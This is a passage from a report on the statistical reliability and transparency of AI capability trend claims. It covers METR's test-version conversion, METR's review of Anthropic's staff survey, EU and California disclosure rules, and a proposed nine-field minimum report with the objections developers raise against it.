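The audit also measured what happens to a trend when a test changes version. Seven models had horizons on both the first version of METR's suite and Time Horizon 1.1. Costa fitted a line to them:

$$\log_2(\text{new horizon}) = \alpha + \beta \log_2(\text{old horizon}).$$

If $\beta$ were 1, the revision would have multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left the doubling time unchanged. The estimate was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so each doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Dividing METR's old doubling time since 2023, 165 days, by 1.21 gives about 137 days, close to the 131 METR calculated from the new suite. For the trend since 2024, the same conversion takes the doubling time from 109 days to 90, and METR calculated 89. A reader with only seven pairs of scores could therefore have predicted most of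 the change in the trend.

Seven pairs are still too few for a precise conversion. Costa calculates that they would reliably detect only a change in slope of at least about 25%, and that detecting a 10% change would take about 31 models with the same noise and spread of scores. Choosing models from across the whole range of scores would reduce the number of models needed.

The conversion can also depend on the scale. For six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, Costa found that $\beta$ was 0.98 in log-odds and 1.31 in plain percentages. The gaps between models therefore stayed about the same in log-odds but grew by about a third in percentage points.

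Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR. By a standard measure of concentration, the evidence was equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. This is partly because Costa built the sample with METR's horizon as the intended measure of capability. But the 52 results come from one suite, and any fault in that suite's tasks is common to all of them, so they can't confirm one another as independent tests would.

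Costa proposes that every dated forecast come with a packet of six items:

- what the forecast is about, and for which population of tasks or models;
- the test's version and how it links to earlier versions;
- the exact model, software, tools, judge and computing budget;
- the data that connect the predictor to the outcome, and how the analyst handled gaps;
- where the data came from and whether anyone has replicated them;
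- a plan, fixed in advance, for scoring the forecast against later results.

Forecasters can write the first and last items themselves. For private sets, most of the rest has to come from the developer.

### METR's review of a survey of 16 people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had passed most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

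METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives details that this summary left out. Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic followed up with only those five, and reported that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question again. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

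METR considered the small sample a minor issue and the answer options a significant one. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who estimated a 1% chance and someone who estimated 49% would have given the same answer. A larger sample would not have fixed this. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage, and wording the survey more neutrally. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

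METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate. It relied partly on its own tests and the model's months of public use. Anthropic had also shown METR private results from its capability index, which helped persuade METR that the risk was lower, but readers of the public report could not assess those results.

### What the law requires

The EU's rules come closest to requiring error estimates, but developers report mostly to the regulator rather than the public. The safety chapter of the EU's code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits developers to rigorous evaluations, but its glossary lists large enough samples and measures of statistical significance and power only as examples of how to show rigour. Developers must give the EU's AI Office all results relevant to a model's systemic risks and describe the tasks, the scoring and how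 scores compare across model versions. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks.

Five sample items can show what a test looks like but are too few to check its quality. If a tenth of the test's items had wrong answer keys, a random sample of five would contain no faulty items 59% of the time.

The code does require developers to report uncertainty in one forecast that matters for trends. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached, and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. They have to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive information from the summary.

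The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that following it is optional because a company can show compliance with the underlying law in other ways.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It does not require item counts or confidence intervals. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Developers send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, so forecasters don't see them.

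A developer can therefore comply with either set of rules and still publish a trend line that nobody outside can check.

### A minimum report

The table below lists nine things a developer should publish with a trend claim, starting with those that are most useful for the effort they take. The last column gives rough defaults, based on the cases in earlier sections, for a forecaster to use when the information is missing.

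| Field | Error it lets a reader bound | What to assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every model tested, with dates and scores, including those left off the line | Lucky record-setters and an imprecise slope | The newest score is too high by one standard deviation of the scatter |
| 2. Number of items, and which ones are related | Sampling error | 40 items, or half the stated number if only the groups are missing |
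| 3. Fitting rule and breakpoint, fixed beforehand | False acceleration from searching for a break | The analyst chose the breakpoint after seeing the chart |
| 4. Version history, with old and new scores for the same models | A change of slope caused by a revision | The series ends at each revision |
| 5. Harness and token budget for each model | Gains that come from test conditions | The newest model had better tools or more tokens, which could explain a gain of up to 5 points |
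| 6. How and when the developer chose the items | Regression to the mean | The developer kept items that its newest model at the time had failed, so that model's score is too low |
| 7. Results under alternative choices | Dependence on the analyst's decisions | The published slope ratio is the highest of several |
| 8. Share of items that the best models nearly always solve | False slowdown | Any flattening above about 85% is uninformative |
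| 9. Grader version and audited error rates | Grader drift | With an AI judge, a gain of up to 10 points could be drift |

These defaults are deliberately sceptical, so a developer with a sound claim benefits from filling in the fields. The defaults are unlikely to all be true of one claim, so a forecaster should try them one at a time and see which would change the conclusion.

The list of models comes first because it lets readers do much of the remaining analysis themselves. With the eight dates and scores from the invented series in the first section, a reader could refit the line, move the breakpoint or leave out the newest model, and find out within minutes how much the apparent acceleration depends on Model 8. To recalculate an index that combines many sets, readers also need the scores on each set.

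A developer can easily publish the number of items and the breakpoint, but it has to set the breakpoint before the results are in. A dated public note, written before the next model is ready, is enough. In it, the developer should list the models that will count, the formula for the line and the date at which the analyst will split the series.

Version histories take more work to produce because the developer may have to rerun old models. They still rank fourth because METR's revision alone made the trend about a fifth steeper. The share of items near the ceiling is easy to calculate but matters mainly when a trend seems to flatten, so it should rank first for a claim that progress has slowed.

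Grader audits come last because they take so long. If an expert needs 20 minutes to check an answer, checking 200 takes about 67 hours. A program that compares short answers with a key needs only a brief check, but a developer that replaced its AI judge partway through a series should treat the audit as essential.

### One published claim against the table

Anthropic reported in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview that the slope of its capability index had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3. The claim compares with the minimum report as follows.

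| Field | What Anthropic published | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every model tested | A chart, and the rule that only frontier models count towards the slope; no table of scores | Partly |
| 2. Items and groups | "Hundreds" of benchmarks; no item counts | Partly |
| 3. Rule and breakpoint fixed beforehand | The rule and three breakpoints, but in the same document as the result | Partly |
| 4. Version history | No old and new scores side by side | No |
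| 5. Harness and budget | Each model's best-scoring configuration counts; no list of budgets | Partly |
| 6. Choice of items | Benchmarks that staff regularly track; no list or dates | Partly |
| 7. Alternative choices | Ratios for three breakpoints; other checks described without numbers | Partly |
| 8. Items near the ceiling | A statement that most benchmarks were too easy for the model; no share | Partly |
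| 9. Grader | No list of graders or error rates for the index | No |

None of the fields is complete. The most important omission is the table of scores, which would have let readers calculate an interval for the ratio seven months before METR published one from inside the company. Anthropic's next card gave a lower figure for the earlier slope, and without a version history readers could not trace the difference.

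To its credit, Anthropic published the lowest ratio as well as the highest. Publishing only the highest, 4.3, could have impressed readers more.

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 shows that a fuller report is feasible, even though only about 15% of the suite's tasks are public. METR reported the number of tasks, old and new horizons for the same models, doubling times from several starting dates, and a comparison of its old and new test software. It did worse on the sixth field because it had no strict rule for choosing which tasks to add. But METR has no products to protect, and developers have objections that it doesn't share.

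### "The items would leak"

A developer can fill in all nine fields without publishing any items. The developer can also release a table of anonymised results, with one row per item, one column per model, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. For 300 items and eight models, the cells take up 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes. Each row also needs a permanent random label and the number of the group it belongs to, such as the laboratory procedure or experiment that the item came from.

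A reader can use this table to calculate paired intervals, correct for related items, count the items that every model solves, and see how the slope changes when any one group of items is removed. The reader can also check whether a sudden gain came from the whole set or from one cluster of similar questions. If each model ran several times, the cells can hold success rates instead.

The table can't show whether the questions are any good, because 300 trivial or badly worded items could also produce perfectly regular results. Readers must also trust the developer to report the marks honestly.

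An outsider can address both problems by writing a second set, keeping it sealed and running each new model on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, recommends funding such held-out sets outside the leading labs and strictly limiting who can see them. A sealed set can be fairly small if it only has to confirm a large gain. With 100 items, scores near 50% and a typical correlation between models, it would detect a true gap of 14 percentage points four times out of five.

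The questions still reach the developer's servers when the outsider runs the model there. Developers that sign the EU code promise not to store or analyse outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, except to assess and reduce systemic risk after a model's release. They also promise not to train on this data without permission. Outsiders will find it hard to verify that a company keeps these promises, so a sealed set is safest if the evaluator regularly refreshes it while keeping some anchor items.

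### "The results are commercial secrets"

Even anonymised results could show competitors that a company's unreleased model is far ahead, or that its models are weak at a particular kind of work. Neutral labels such as "Group 7" hide the kind of work, and delaying publication by a few months removes much of the commercial value of the remaining information. A developer can also publish its token budgets without publishing the software that uses the tokens, which is more sensitive.

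Chan and colleagues suggest giving sensitive measurements of AI research automation only to auditors or government officials, or publishing them as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect each company but hide its trend, and one company's speedup could cancel out another's slowdown. They would be more useful for forecasting AI progress as a whole than for judging a single developer's claim.

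Giving an auditor access preserves the company's own trend, but readers then have to trust the auditor's summary. How much they can trust it depends partly on the terms of access. When METR reviewed the February risk report, a confidentiality agreement let Anthropic remove sensitive information, and Anthropic could also veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR published reviews that criticised the report, but readers can't tell whether a veto has ever stopped a harsher review. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

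California's redaction rule, in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, is a good model for handling information that a developer leaves out. A developer may remove trade secrets from the documents it must publish, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could do the same with a trend claim by stating, for example, that it left out two evaluation sets because they describe unreleased chips. A forecaster could then judge whether the reason is related to the scores.

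Sarma and colleagues point out that a company may be reluctant to share measurements of research automation if its competitors don't. A common format and publication date would help, because no company would have to go first.

### "Some items are dangerous"

Questions about pathogens or unpatched software flaws have to stay secret indefinitely, so a promise to publish them later is no use. A developer can still prove that it fixed the list before testing, by using a cryptographic commitment:

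1. The developer writes each item to a file, together with its answer key and grading rule, and adds a long random number.
2. It runs each file through a public hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a fixed-length fingerprint.
3. It publishes the fingerprints, with a date, before it tests the first model.
4. Later, it shows some or all of the files to an inspector with the right clearance, who recomputes the fingerprints and compares them.

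Changing a single character in a file changes its fingerprint, and no known practical method produces a different file with the same fingerprint. The random number stops outsiders from checking a guessed question against the published list.

The inspector should choose which items to see, and can also check their quality. If a tenth of the 300 items were faulty, a random sample of 30 would include at least one faulty item 96% of the time. The inspector doesn't have to publish the sampled items, so they can stay in the set.

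A commitment would expose a developer that quietly dropped or rewrote items after seeing the results, but not one that committed to ten lists and reported only the best. To prevent such selective reporting, the developer has to number its commitments in a public log and account for every one. An inspector also can't tell from the fingerprints whether the reported scores came from those items, or whether the developer kept similar material out of the model's training data. Checking the scores requires the test records, and checking for similar material requires access to the training data.

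### "It costs too much"

Most of the fields take a few hours to write, but grader audits and reruns of old models take more time or computing. Anthropic's virus-shell task, for example, takes up to 960 hours of processor time per model, so rerunning eight models after a revision could take 7,680 hours. Rerunning only three models, from different parts of the score range, would cut that to 2,880 hours and still show roughly whether the revision had widened the gaps between models' scores. For tasks this long, leaving the old items unchanged and adding new ones beside them usually takes less processor time.

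A developer can also publish less detail for a weaker claim. To say that one model is better than another, it only has to give the number of items, the test conditions, and how many items each model solved that the other failed. A claim about the yearly rate also needs the full list of models and the version history. Only a claim of acceleration needs all nine fields, and developers make such claims rarely enough that the extra work is manageable.

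A long compulsory form could also backfire. Reuel and colleagues designed their cards to be useful even when partly complete, because developers had largely ignored earlier checklists that they had to fill in by hand. The same approach would work here if forecasters applied the defaults consistently. A blank field would then weaken the claim without invalidating the report.

### When the developer chooses whether to publish

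A complete report on one trend doesn't show the trends that the developer calculated but didn't publish. Suppose a developer checks its chart after each of ten releases and announces an acceleration whenever the change in slope passes a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If progress were steady and the tests were independent, the developer would still have about a 40% chance of announcing at least one acceleration. Successive charts share most of their data, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

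A developer should publish the same chart, with the same fields, at every major release, whatever it shows. Readers could then count the releases that showed no notable change.
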